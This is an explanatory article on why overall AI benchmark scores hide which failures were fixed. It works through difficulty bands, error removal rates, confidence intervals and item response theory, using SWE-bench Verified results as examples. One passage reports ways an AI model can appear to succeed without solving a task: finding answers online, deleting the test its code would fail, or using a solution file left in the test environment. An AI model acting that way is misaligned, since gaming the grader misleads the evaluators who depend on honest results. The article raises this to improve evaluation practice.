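# Which failures were fixed: breaking AI progress down by type of error

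## What an overall score shows and what it leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that people use to compare AI models. Much of the news about AI progress consists of benchmark results, such as a new model scoring 65% where last year's scored 50%. A rise like that means some failures went away, but it does not show which ones. The new model may make fewer mistakes on problems the old one was already capable of solving, or it may solve problems that were too hard for the old one.

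The smallest part of a benchmark is the item, which NAAIMES, an evaluation network of nine countries and the European Union, defines in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as "an individual question or problem in an evaluation". Benchmarks vary widely in the number and kind of items they contain. Wolfe, in *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark*, describes MMLU, a test of general knowledge with about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions. Experts in biology, chemistry and physics wrote the GPQA questions so that a clever person from outside the field would get most of them wrong even with a web browser. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, an item is a reported problem in a real software project, and the model has to change the code to fix it.

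A grader decides whether each answer counts as correct. For a multiple-choice question, a short program compares the model's letter with the answer key. For SWE-bench Verified, the grader runs the project's own tests, and a change passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking others. A second language model often grades free-text answers.

A harness is the software that connects a model to a benchmark's items. It gives the model its task, lets it call tools such as a web browser or a command line, and collects its output. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that testing an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps) means testing the model and its harness together. Even simple tests can vary in setup. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, four popular software libraries each use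 a different wording to put the GPQA Diamond questions to a model. Two scores on the same benchmark may therefore come from slightly different tests.

The last step is averaging. The score is usually the number of items passed divided by the total number of items, so every item counts the same. MMLU labels some of its subjects by level, from elementary to professional, but its overall average ignores these labels. *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the practice to reporting a single exam average without the answers to the individual questions.

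### Two models with the same score

A hypothetical benchmark has 100 items, 70 easy and 30 hard. A skilled person needs a few minutes for an easy item and several hours for a hard one. Researchers can also estimate difficulty from many models' answers, using the statistical methods of item response theory. The old model passes 45 easy items and 5 hard ones, so it scores 50 and fails 25 items of each kind. It has two successors, which are tested on the same benchmark.

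| | Easy items passed (of 70) | Hard items passed (of 30) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Model A | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| Model B | 45 | 20 | 65 |

Model A fixed 15 failures, all on easy tasks, and Model B fixed 15, all on hard tasks. A reader who sees only the last column will call them equally good, but someone who works only on hard tasks would find that A succeeds at one in six, the same as the old model, while B succeeds at two in three.

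Hu, Zhang and colleagues use a simulated pair of this kind in *EIP* to argue that plain accuracy obscures whether a model solves difficult items or mostly easy ones. Real pairs seldom differ so cleanly, but milder cases exist. In *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026), two models differ by seven correct answers on 5,761 items, yet one does better on a task about adjective order and the other on a task about logical deduction. Real successors also fail some items that their predecessors passed, so a rise of 15 points can come from 15 items fixed, or from 20 fixed and 5 broken.

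### Groups of items and kinds of error

The question of which failures went away is ambiguous because "failure class" has two meanings. A class can be a group of items, such as hard tasks, chemistry questions, or jobs that take a person a whole day. It can also be a kind of error, such as misreading the data or calling the wrong tool.

A breakdown of failures by difficulty does not give a breakdown by type of error, or vice versa. Suppose the old model failed 50 items, misreading the data in 30 and calling the wrong tool in 20. Model A then removes 15 easy failures. These could all be misreadings, all wrong tool calls, or a mix, and the count by difficulty would be the same. Likewise, a drop in misreadings from 30 to 15 is as consistent with model A as with model B. To answer both questions, an evaluator has to record the item's difficulty group and the type of error for each failure.

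The two breakdowns also rest on different evidence. An evaluator can group items before any model has seen them, but sorting errors by type requires reading and judging what the model did, usually with another model's help. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026), for example, uses a judge model to identify the first major error in each failed answer and give it a short label, then merges the labels into broader types.

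Breaking errors down by type gives information that an overall score leaves out. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) opens with the example of one model that misreads a problem and another that reasons correctly and then slips. Accuracy counts the two errors the same, though they would need different repairs. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), which studies models that have to return data in a prescribed format, three models fail at nearly the same rate, between 13.6% and 16.0%, but each has a different most common error, so an engineer can't tell from the rate alone what to repair.

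### What it means to fix a failure

In the strictest sense, a model has fixed a failure if it will never get that item wrong again. A model's output varies between attempts, so hardly any test can establish this, and a single pass is weak evidence for it. For example, Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

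More often, the model still fails the item, but less frequently than before. Say it used to pass on one attempt in five and now passes on four in five. If the benchmark allows one attempt, the item will probably show up as fixed, but a user who brings the same task every day will still see the model fail about once a week. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares generations of models and distinguishes between solving tasks that were out of reach and solving already solvable tasks more consistently.

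A failure can also appear fixed because the grader no longer catches it, even though it persists. NAAIMES lists several ways this happens: the model finds the benchmark's answers online, deletes the test that its code would have failed, or comes across a solution file left in the testing environment. A model can also reason badly about a multiple-choice question and still choose the right letter.

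The ordinary count of fixed items, those the old model failed and the new one passes, mixes all of these together because each adds one point to the score.

### The claim that only easy failures go away

According to a common account of AI progress, scores rise mainly because easy failures disappear while hard ones remain. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) presents a careful version of this account, in which models solve the easy items in a benchmark "first and fastest" and a small set of hard items remains unsolved for a long time. Esposito and Zhang expect models to solve those items eventually, after which the benchmark can no longer be used to distinguish between good models. Their claim is about order and speed, so it would not be refuted if a model solved a hard item next year. In the invented example, Model A fits the claim perfectly and Model B contradicts it.

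The claim contains two statements, and one can be true while the other is false. Imagine a benchmark with 80 easy and 20 hard items, and an old model that fails half of each. Its successor fixes half of the failures in each group, which is 20 easy and 5 hard. Four fifths of the gain comes from easy items, so the first statement looks right. But the second is wrong, because the successor fixes the same share of hard failures as easy ones. Easy items account for most of the gain only because there are more of them.

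Where the items sit on the range of difficulty therefore matters a great deal. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, give this a simple form. Write $s(z)$ for a model's success rate on items of difficulty $z$, and let the benchmark's $n$ items have difficulties $z_1, \dots, z_n$. The score is then

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(z_i),$$

and the gain from one model to the next is the average improvement at the difficulties where the benchmark happens to have items. Turn the mix of the first example around, to 30 easy items and 70 hard ones, and keep each model's success rates as they were. Model A's gain shrinks from 15 points to about 6, and Model B's grows to 35. Neither model has changed. Sun and colleagues add that a benchmark may have no items at all over some stretch of difficulty. A model can improve a lot within that stretch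 without moving the score, and running the same test again and again will not reveal it.

Even with the items settled, whether hard failures lag depends on how improvement is measured. Suppose a model's score rises from 90% to 95% on easy items and from 10% to 20% on hard ones. In percentage points, the hard items improved twice as much. Measured by the share of failures eliminated, the easy items improved more, because the model got rid of half its easy failures and only a ninth of its hard ones. On the log-odds scale, which stretches out differences close to 0% and 100%, the two gains are almost equal. The same four numbers can be used to defend or attack the claim that hard failures "lag", so the claim means little unless it specifies the scale.

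The remaining condition is that the test itself is sound, and two likely faults make the claim look truer than it is. First, some items are broken because the instructions are ambiguous or the grader rejects correct answers. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails an item on every one of many attempts, the usual cause is a faulty item, not an incapable model. Some of the "hard" failures that persist may therefore come from broken items, which no improvement in the models could fix. Second, benchmark questions leak into the text on which developers train their models. Esposito and Zhang argue that easy questions are more likely to leak, since specialists write the hard ones under tighter control and fewer copies circulate. Models can then stop failing easy questions because they have memorized the answers.

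A change of harness can also change the score. Epoch AI reports that on SWE-bench Verified, the choice of harness alone changes one model's score by up to 15%, about the size of the whole gain in the invented example. If only an average is public, nobody can separate these effects from real improvement on that benchmark. Jiang and colleagues similarly complain that although average accuracy on MMLU has kept rising, one cannot know how much of the rise reflects greater ability without results for individual items.

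### Who needs to know

The answer determines which model to deploy. A company that wants routine customer questions answered should prefer Model A, whose failure rate on easy items fell from 36% to 14%. A company that hopes to hand over tasks that take several hours gains nothing from Model A. The score of 65 doesn't help either company choose, even though Jiang and colleagues observe that evaluations have become the main evidence for using AI systems in high-stakes fields.

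People who judge a model's risks have the opposite interest in the same table. One reason to run an evaluation, according to NAAIMES, is to assess whether a model could help someone carry out cyberattacks. If the benchmark covers such skills, failures on the hard items are reassuring, because a difficult step that the model cannot do still requires a human expert. Model A still has all 25 of those failures, while Model B has 10.

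Forecasters perhaps have the most to lose from ignoring this difference. Extending the rise from 50 to 65 by another 15 points gives a prediction of 80 for either model's successor. Model A has only 10 easy failures left, so its successor can reach 75 by fixing them all, but to go higher it has to solve hard items that both the old model and Model A failed. Nothing in the record suggests how soon this will happen. Model B's successor could reach 90 without solving any more hard items. The EA Forum post *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* advises against extending trend lines on such scores, because a point on a mix of tasks is not a natural unit, and ten points early on may represent much more or less progress than ten points later. The post has fewer reservations about measures such as the time horizon, which rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, in human working time.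 With an ordinary score, the forecaster has to check which items the new model solved.

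## Splitting a gain by difficulty band

The simplest way to see where a gain came from is to sort a benchmark's items into difficulty bands and score both models on each band. A band is a set of items of similar difficulty, such as all the tasks that take a skilled person between one and four hours. The calculation uses only the size of each band and the two models' success rates in it, so anyone can do it from a published table that gives those numbers.

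Suppose band $b$ holds a share $w_b$ of the items. The old model passes a fraction $p_b$ of them and the new model a fraction $p'_b$. Since every item counts the same, the overall score is the average of the band rates, weighted by band size, and the gain splits exactly:

$$S' - S = \sum_b w_b\,(p'_b - p_b).$$

Each term is one band's contribution, which is the band's share of the items times the rise in its success rate. Contributions are in percentage points and add up to the total gain. If the new model does worse in a band, that band's contribution is negative.

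A contribution mixes the size of a band with the pace of improvement in it. The error removal rate isolates the pace. It is the fraction of a band's earlier failures that the newer model no longer makes, which one can estimate from band totals as

$$r_b = \frac{p'_b - p_b}{1 - p_b}.$$

This estimate is slightly too low if the new model fails some items that the old one passed, because those new failures cancel some of the repairs. Combining the two formulas gives a band's contribution as $w_b \times (1-p_b) \times r_b$. A contribution can therefore be large because the band is large, because the old model failed many of its items, or because the new model fixed a large share of those failures.

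### From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Claude Opus 4.5

A real example is Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page that the testing company updated until September 2026. It lists 88 runs of the programming benchmark, nearly all with the same harness, which gives the model a command line as its only tool. Vals AI splits each score by how long human annotators thought a developer would need for the repair.

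Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 54.4% of the 500 tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.4%. The gain of 22.0 points breaks down like this:

| Human repair time | Tasks | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Contribution (points) | Error removal rate | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 73% | 88% | 5.8 | 56% | 1.0 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 48% | 75% | 14.1 | 52% | 1.2 |
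| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 14% | 40% | 2.2 | 30% | 1.4 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% | – |

Tasks of 15 minutes to an hour supplied almost two thirds of the gain, about six times as much as tasks of one to four hours. The contributions differ because the first band has 261 tasks and the second has 42. Success rates rose by nearly the same amount in both, 27 and 26 points respectively. Vals AI observes that models that do well on tasks of 15 minutes to an hour tend to score higher overall. This follows almost automatically, because these tasks make up 52% of the score.

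Whether the hard failures "stayed put" depends on which column is used. By error removal rate, the harder tasks lagged: Opus 4.5 eliminated more than half the failures on tasks under an hour, but less than a third of those on tasks of one to four hours. In percentage points, the one-to-four-hour tasks improved more than the quickest ones, by 26 points against 15. On the log-odds scale, they improved the most. Their odds of success roughly quadrupled, from about 1:6 to 2:3, while the odds on the quickest tasks rose by a factor of about 2.7, equivalent to a rise of 1.0 in log-odds.

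All of these figures are correct and describe the same runs. Someone who has to fix the model's mistakes will care about the failures that remain, and Opus 4.5 still failed six in ten of the one-to-four-hour tasks. The rise in the success rate from one in seven to two in five will be more impressive to a reader who wants to know whether models are becoming able to do long tasks.

### From Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 5

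Claude Opus 5 solved 97.0% of the same tasks with the same harness, another 20.6 points.

| Human repair time | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 5 | Contribution (points) | Error removal rate | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 88% | 98% | 3.9 | 83% | 1.9 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 75% | 97% | 11.5 | 88% | 2.4 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 40% | 90% | 4.2 | 83% | 2.6 |
| Over 4 hours | 0% | 100% | 0.6 | 100% | – |

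(Vals AI rounds the band percentages, so these contributions add up to 20.2 instead of 20.6.)

This time, even the error removal rate, the measure least favorable to hard failures, was about the same for hard failures as for easy ones. In each of the three larger bands, Opus 5 fixed between 83% and 88% of Opus 4.5's failures. The error removal rates in the first table could be cited as evidence that progress fixes easy failures and leaves hard ones, but nothing in the second table supports that view.

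The 42 tasks of one to four hours are 8.4% of the benchmark, but they accounted for a fifth of this gain. The smaller gain from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 was even more concentrated in the longer tasks. The score rose from 78.2% to 82.0%, a net gain of 19 tasks. The band percentages imply that nine of those 19 were one-to-four-hour tasks and one more was among the three longest tasks. Both models scored 90% on the quickest tasks.

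For models near the top of the table, human repair time no longer predicts which tasks they will fail. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 solved every task that annotators estimated would take more than an hour, but missed 3% of the quickest tasks and 5% of those between 15 minutes and an hour. Faulty tests may explain some of the remaining failures, and memorized solutions may account for some of the passes, because the repairs are public. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because the scores have saturated.

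### Why no scale is neutral

Log-odds have no ceiling for gains to run into, but they are no more a natural unit than the raw scores that *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* criticizes. The S-shaped logistic curve that converts log-odds into success rates is a convention, as an EA Forum post, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, explains. Other curves fit benchmark data just as well and give different sizes to the same steps. Whether hard tasks gained "more" therefore partly depends on the choice of curve.

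This has little effect on rankings. If one model scores higher than another on a test of some skill, it is probably better at that skill, however the scale is stretched. It is a problem for claims about how much better, such as "the hard tasks improved less than the easy ones", which compares two gains that start from different levels.

The better measure can depend on the intended use. In the longer post's example, an autopilot may be equally useless at 90% and 99% reliability, and only the last fractions of a percent make it fit to fly. The error removal rate is the natural measure for that use. A system that makes scientific breakthroughs would be valuable at almost any success rate, so raising a band from 0% to 10% matters more than raising one from 80% to 95%.

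Bands can also be compared by how much later a hard band reaches a level that an easier band has already reached. This lag doesn't depend on the scale, because stretching the vertical axis would move both figures together. Opus 4.5 solved 75% of the tasks between 15 minutes and an hour, and the series reached 74% on tasks of one to four hours with Opus 4.8, three versions later. Opus 4.8 solved 88% of the tasks between 15 minutes and an hour, and Opus 5, the next Opus model in the table, solved 90% of the one-to-four-hour tasks, so the lag shrank. Release dates would be a better unit than versions, because a company can release several small updates or a single large one.

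### How much 42 tasks can show

The one-to-four-hour band carries most of the argument and has only 42 tasks. If one regards them as a sample of all similar tasks, the usual standard error of a success rate $p$ measured on $n$ tasks is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For $p = 0.40$ and $n = 42$, the standard error is 0.076, so a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 15 points, either way. The true rate for Opus 4.5 on tasks like these could plausibly be anywhere between 25% and 55%. Reducing the margin to 5 points would require about 370 tasks in the band.

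Even this formula understates the uncertainty in small bands, because it relies on the central limit theorem, which is accurate only for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 test results for models with known success rates, using 3, 10, 30 or 100 items each, and counted how often the interval contained the true rate. At 100 items, the "95%" intervals contained it 92.5% of the time, and the smaller samples did worse. The formula fails completely when a model passes every item or none. Opus 5 solved all three of the longest tasks, so its standard error there is zero, which would mean that its true success rate on such tasks is certain to be 100%.

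Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which pulls the estimate toward 50% and never shrinks to nothing:

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong data in small samples. For the three longest tasks, the Wilson interval for Opus 5 is 44% to 100%. For the one-to-four-hour tasks, it is 7% to 28% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 27% to 56% for Opus 4.5 and 78% to 96% for Opus 5.

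The jump to Opus 5 is far too big to be chance, but the comparison of bands in the first table is much less certain. A rough calculation, treating the two models' results as independent, puts the error removal rate between 8% and 47% on one-to-four-hour tasks and between 38% and 62% on tasks of 15 minutes to an hour. These ranges overlap, so the lag on the longer tasks is likely but not certain. The log-odds ranking is even less certain. The rise of 1.4 on one-to-four-hour tasks could be anything from 0.3 to 2.5, which easily includes the rise of 1.0 on the quickest tasks. Log-odds are also very sensitive to single results near the ceiling, and one more or one fewer failure among the 194 quickest tasks would move Opus 5's figure by about 0.3.

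Results for individual tasks could reduce the margin of error on the 26-point rise. Both models attempted the same 42 tasks, and if Opus 4.5 solved every task that Gemini 2.5 Pro did, the margin would shrink from about 18 points to 13. The band totals don't show whether it did.

Each difficulty band is in effect a small benchmark and needs its own interval, even though SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in total. Bowyer and colleagues, who mention the benchmark's four difficulty levels among their examples, argue that evaluators have to treat the parts of a benchmark separately because items from different parts are not draws from the same population.

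### Choosing the bands before seeing the results

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 equally difficult items. An evaluator runs it once, labels the 50 or so items it failed "hard" and the others "easy", and then runs the same model again. Success rises from 0% to about 50% on the "hard" items and drops from 100% to about 50% on the "easy" ones. The model hasn't changed; the rates shift because the evaluator sorted the items by chance results from the first run.

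Real studies avoid anything this crude, but they can still have a milder form of the problem. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, from the UK AI Security Institute, examined whether newer models extend their reach mostly to harder tasks. It counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two separate attempts. The gains in reach leaned toward harder tasks on four of six benchmarks, and this tendency was statistically significant on three of them: a set of cybersecurity challenges, the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and the command-line benchmark TerminalBench. The gains did not lean toward harder tasks on the other two benchmarks, which test medical conversations and expert knowledge.

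That is evidence against the idea that only easy failures go away. However, the study defines a task's difficulty by the median success rate of the same models whose progress it measures. Tasks that every model solves count as easy and leave no room for improvement, while tasks that only the newest models solve count as hard. Some of the concentration of gains on hard tasks may therefore come from the definition itself. Difficulty ratings from people, or from a separate group of models, would avoid this problem.

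The bands on SWE-bench Verified don't have this problem. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers examined 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, three to a task. Besides checking for unclear instructions and unfair tests, they estimated how long a developer would need to work out and write the solution. They made these estimates before any of the models in the two tables came out.

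The estimates are rough as measurements of time. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports a small check by METR, an organization that measures what AI agents can do. METR had engineers carry out four of the repairs from the "under 15 minutes" band, which took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The bands are more reliable as an ordering. Brand and Denain found that the original human repairs changed 5 lines of code on average in the quickest band, 14 in the next and 50 in the one-to-four-hour band. A comparison between bands depends mainly on the order being right.

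### Why band sizes must be public

If a report gives success rates by difficulty band but not the number of tasks in each band, readers can't calculate how much each band contributed to the overall gain or put a confidence interval on any rate. They also can't tell when "100% on tasks over four hours" refers to only three tasks.

Sizes also matter when the mix of items changes between two tests. If the bands' shares go from $w_b$ to $w'_b$, the difference in score has two parts:

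$$S' - S = \sum_b w_b\,(p'_b - p_b) + \sum_b (w'_b - w_b)\,p'_b.$$

The first sum reflects changes in success within bands, and the second reflects the new mix. OpenAI faced this problem when it introduced SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on the new version, with the best harness for each. The mix had shifted toward easier tasks. About 22% of the original tasks were estimated to take more than an hour, compared with 9% of the verified ones. A change in mix alone would have left success within each band the same, but OpenAI found that it rose, most clearly in the two easiest bands, which had the most tasks. OpenAI took this as a sign that the screening had removed impossible tasks of every length.

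OpenAI kept as many tasks above an hour as it could and filled the remaining places at random. The 9% share of hard tasks therefore reflects how many survived the screening and has little to do with how often such repairs come up at work. OpenAI counts 196 tasks under 15 minutes and Vals AI counts 194, so at least two tasks have changed bands.

Given each band's success rate and size, a reader can replace the benchmark's mix of tasks with a more relevant one. For a company whose work is 20% quick fixes, 30% tasks of 15 minutes to an hour, and 50% tasks of one to four hours, Gemini 2.5 Pro would score 36%, Opus 4.5 would score 60% and Opus 5 would score 94%. The gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 would be 34 points, much larger than the 24-point gain from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Opus 4.5. On the benchmark itself, the later gain was slightly smaller than the earlier one, 20.6 points compared with 22.0.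 Whether a trend line shows progress slowing down or speeding up therefore depends partly on which tasks the benchmark includes.

### Difficulty as a continuous range

Bands are coarse, because a task of 65 minutes and one of almost four hours count as equally hard. In October 2026, Sun and colleagues instead gave each item its own position $z$ on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). They estimated the positions with item response theory, mostly from the answers of 12 models of very different strength. If $\Delta(z)$ is the new model's advantage at difficulty $z$, the gain on the benchmark, $D_B$, is the average of $\Delta$ over the benchmark's items. The gain that matters to a particular user, $D_\mu$, is the average of $\Delta$ over the difficulties that this user meets, which Sun and colleagues call the target distribution $\mu$.

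Their first result limits how far apart the two gains can be:

$$|D_B - D_\mu| \le L \cdot W_1(\nu_B, \mu).$$

Here $\nu_B$ is the benchmark's distribution of difficulties. $W_1$, the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance the items would have to move along the scale to turn the benchmark's mix into the target mix. $L$ caps how steeply the new model's advantage can change with difficulty. If $L = 0.5$, the advantages at the easiest and hardest ends can differ by at most 50 points.

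MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, is at a distance of 0.164 from an even spread of difficulties. With $L = 0.5$, the gain on MATH-500 could therefore differ by up to 8.2 points from the gain on an evenly spread test. If one model leads by more than that on the evenly spread test, MATH-500 is sure to rank the two models the same way. The bound is of limited use because it requires knowing $L$, how sharply a model's advantage varies with difficulty. Finding $L$ means testing the model across the whole range of difficulties, and the bound is hardly necessary once those results are available.

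Sun and colleagues use the even spread as the default target when nobody has specified another. They prove that it is the only target for which the measured gain always equals the average improvement over the whole range, wherever on the scale the improvement lies. Ten of the 25 benchmarks they examined were at least 0.10 away from the even spread. A benchmark may have good reasons for a different mix, but readers of its leaderboard should then know that the questions are, say, mostly easy.

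Their second result shows how wide an improvement can be and still go undetected. Let $G$ be the width of the widest gap, meaning a stretch of the scale without items, and suppose a new model improves substantially over a stretch of width $w$. If $w$ is no larger than $G$, the whole improvement may lie inside the gap, and then no statistical test on the benchmark will detect it more often than it raises a false alarm. If $w$ is larger than $G$, at least one item falls within the stretch, so enough repetition will reveal the improvement.

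Eight of the 25 benchmarks had a gap between neighboring items that covered at least a tenth of their difficulty range. Small benchmarks tended to have the widest gaps. The widest gap covered 22% of the range in AMC23, which has 40 problems from an American school mathematics competition, and 15% in a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. But HumanEval, a programming benchmark, had a gap of 17% even with 164 items. The exact widths are uncertain because each depends on only two items, but most benchmarks had much wider gaps than the same number of randomly spread items would produce.

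To test whether such gaps hide real progress, Sun and colleagues gave three small models light extra training aimed at the difficulty range of one gap in AIME, a harder competition with 30 problems a year. Each model attempted every problem 32 times before and after the training. On the original problems, scores rose by 0.1, 1.0 and 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance. When the researchers added one problem whose difficulty fell inside the gap, the gains from training were 2.4, 3.7 and 3.4 points, all statistically significant.

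The effect is striking, but it comes entirely from one problem. Judging from the figures, success on the added problem rose by about 72, 84 and 100 points respectively. This could reflect an improvement across a range of difficulty, or an improvement on one type of problem that the extra training happened to cover. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing several different problems at the same difficulty.

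The method is also limited at the hard end, because Sun and colleagues set the ends of the scale at each benchmark's easiest and hardest items. A benchmark without very hard items can therefore seem to cover the range of difficulty evenly, even though it would not measure any progress above its hardest question.

### Bands by subject

The identity works for any way of dividing the items, as long as each item belongs to exactly one group. Subject is the most common alternative to difficulty. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) tested 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks to measure how evenly they performed across subjects. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, biology outweighs geography, physics, chemistry and environmental science. If a model improved only in biology, that subject's contribution would be large, and the model could overtake one with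 broader knowledge.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues condense the evenness into one number, which they call Harmony. For a group with a share $w_i$ of the items and accuracy $a_i$, they compute

$$K_i = e^{-\left((a_i-\mu)/h\right)^2}, \qquad q_i = \frac{w_i K_i}{\sum_j w_j K_j}, \qquad H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} q_i \log q_i,$$

where $\mu$ is now the overall accuracy, $k$ the number of groups and $h$ a width that sets how quickly a group loses weight as its accuracy departs from the average. $H$ is close to 1 if the groups have similar sizes and similar accuracies, and it falls when one group dominates or stands far from the rest.

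They followed two versions of the OLMo 2 model through training and found that Harmony dipped at first and then climbed steadily, while accuracy hardly moved. The flat accuracy may have hidden sizable contributions from different subjects that canceled out, as failures disappeared in the weak subjects and appeared in the strong ones. Larger models did not reliably perform more evenly. Harmony rose with size in the Gemma and OLMo families but fell in the Qwen and Llama families.

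Uzunoğlu and colleagues group questions by how similarly a given model distributes its predictions over possible answers, rather than by subject labels fixed in advance, so each model, and each stage of training, gets its own groups. Part of a rise in Harmony may therefore come from regrouping, and nobody can compute a contribution for a group that exists for only one of the two models. The formula can also miss unevenness entirely. With two groups of equal size, $H$ is always 1, because both accuracies are equally far from their average, so a model with 90% accuracy in microbiology and 50% in plant biology would get a perfect score. A table listing the number of questions and success rate for each subject avoids both problems.

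SWE-bench Verified would also benefit from such a table. According to Brand and Denain, nearly half of its tasks come from a single software project, the web framework Django, and the five largest of its twelve projects supply over 80%. A gain on the benchmark may therefore be largely a gain on Django. Splitting by both project and difficulty would show whether the improvement on long tasks extends beyond Django. But twelve projects and four bands make 48 cells for 500 tasks, an average of about ten tasks per cell. With ten tasks and a success rate of 40%, the margin of error is about 30 points either way, so this split requires many more long tasks from other projects.

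## Estimating the difficulty of each item

Item response theory (IRT) is a method from educational testing that estimates each item's difficulty based on which models passed it and which failed it. Sun and colleagues used it to place items on their scale. IRT also predicts how much a model's performance on each item should improve when the model gets better at everything. We can therefore test whether a class of failures is "stuck" by checking whether it improves less than predicted.

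### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The raw material is a table with a row for each model and a column for each item, with a 1 for every pass and a 0 for every failure. The simplest version of IRT, the one-parameter or Rasch model, describes the whole table with one number per row and one per column. Each AI model has an ability $\theta$, each item has a difficulty $b$, and

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta - b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}.$$

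A model whose ability $\theta$ equals an item's difficulty $b$ passes the item half the time. The difference $\theta - b$ is the log-odds of success, so one more unit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7 on every item.

Take three items with difficulties of −2, 0 and 2, and a series of models whose ability rises from −1 to 1 to 3:

| Item | $\theta=-1$ | $\theta=1$ | $\theta=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
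| Easy ($b=-2$) | 73% | 95% | 99% |
| Medium ($b=0$) | 27% | 73% | 95% |
| Hard ($b=2$) | 5% | 27% | 73% |
| Average score | 35% | 65% | 89% |

Each step adds 2 to the log-odds of all three items, so the hard item gains as much on that scale as the others. Yet the first step removes 82% of the failures on the easy item, 63% on the medium one and only 23% on the hard one. The second step removes 86%, 82% and 63% of the remaining failures. A uniform rise in ability of any size removes a larger share of failures from easier items.

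The medium item gains the most in the first step (46 percentage points, compared with 22 for each of the others), and the hard item gains the most in the second.

"Easy failures go first" is therefore the expected pattern for a model that simply got better at everything, and seeing it is no evidence of a barrier. This changes how the step from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified looks. The error removal rates were 56%, 52% and 30%, from the quickest band to the one-to-four-hour band. If the log-odds had risen by 1.2 in every band, those figures would have been about 63%, 53% and 25%. So the one-to-four-hour tasks lagged, but slightly less than a uniform improvement would have made them lag. (This calculation treats the tasks within a band as equally hard, and 42 tasks are too few to tell 30% from 25%.)

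### Steepness, guessing and ceilings

Some items separate weak models from strong ones more sharply than others. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination $a$ for each item:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big).$$

With $a = 0.5$, the success rate on the hard item from the example goes from 18% to 38% to 62% as ability rises. With $a = 2$, it goes from 0.2% to 12% to 88%. After the first increase in ability, an observer could easily mistake the item with $a = 2$ for a permanent failure, just before models start to solve it.

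Fitting the discrimination parameter $a$ can also hide a stuck class. If successive models improve slowly on a class of items, the fit gives those items a low $a$, and their slow improvement then matches the prediction. An evaluator looking for stuck classes should also compare each class with the one-parameter prediction, or check whether low values of $a$ cluster in one class.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, use two more parameters:

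$$P(\text{correct}) = c + (d-c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big).$$

Here $c$ is the success rate of a model that can only guess, about 25% on a question with four options. The ceiling $d$ is the highest success rate that a very able model can reach. An item with a wrong answer key has a low $d$, whereas a difficult item has a high $b$, so the formula can in principle be used to distinguish impossible items from hard ones. In practice this takes a lot of data. Zhou and colleagues fitted all four parameters for 41,871 items using the answers of 12 models, so they had only 12 right-or-wrong answers per item from which to estimate four parameters.

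Difficulty is also the most stable of these parameters. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested about 100 models on the same questions in several languages. The rank correlation between two languages averaged about 0.5 for difficulty on both of its benchmarks, but only about 0.1 for discrimination.

### How the fitting works

Fitting means finding the abilities and difficulties that make the observed table as probable as possible. If $y_{mi}$ is 1 when model $m$ passed item $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_{mi}$ is the probability from the formula, the computer maximizes

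$$\sum_{m,i}\big[\,y_{mi}\log p_{mi} + (1-y_{mi})\log(1-p_{mi})\,\big].$$

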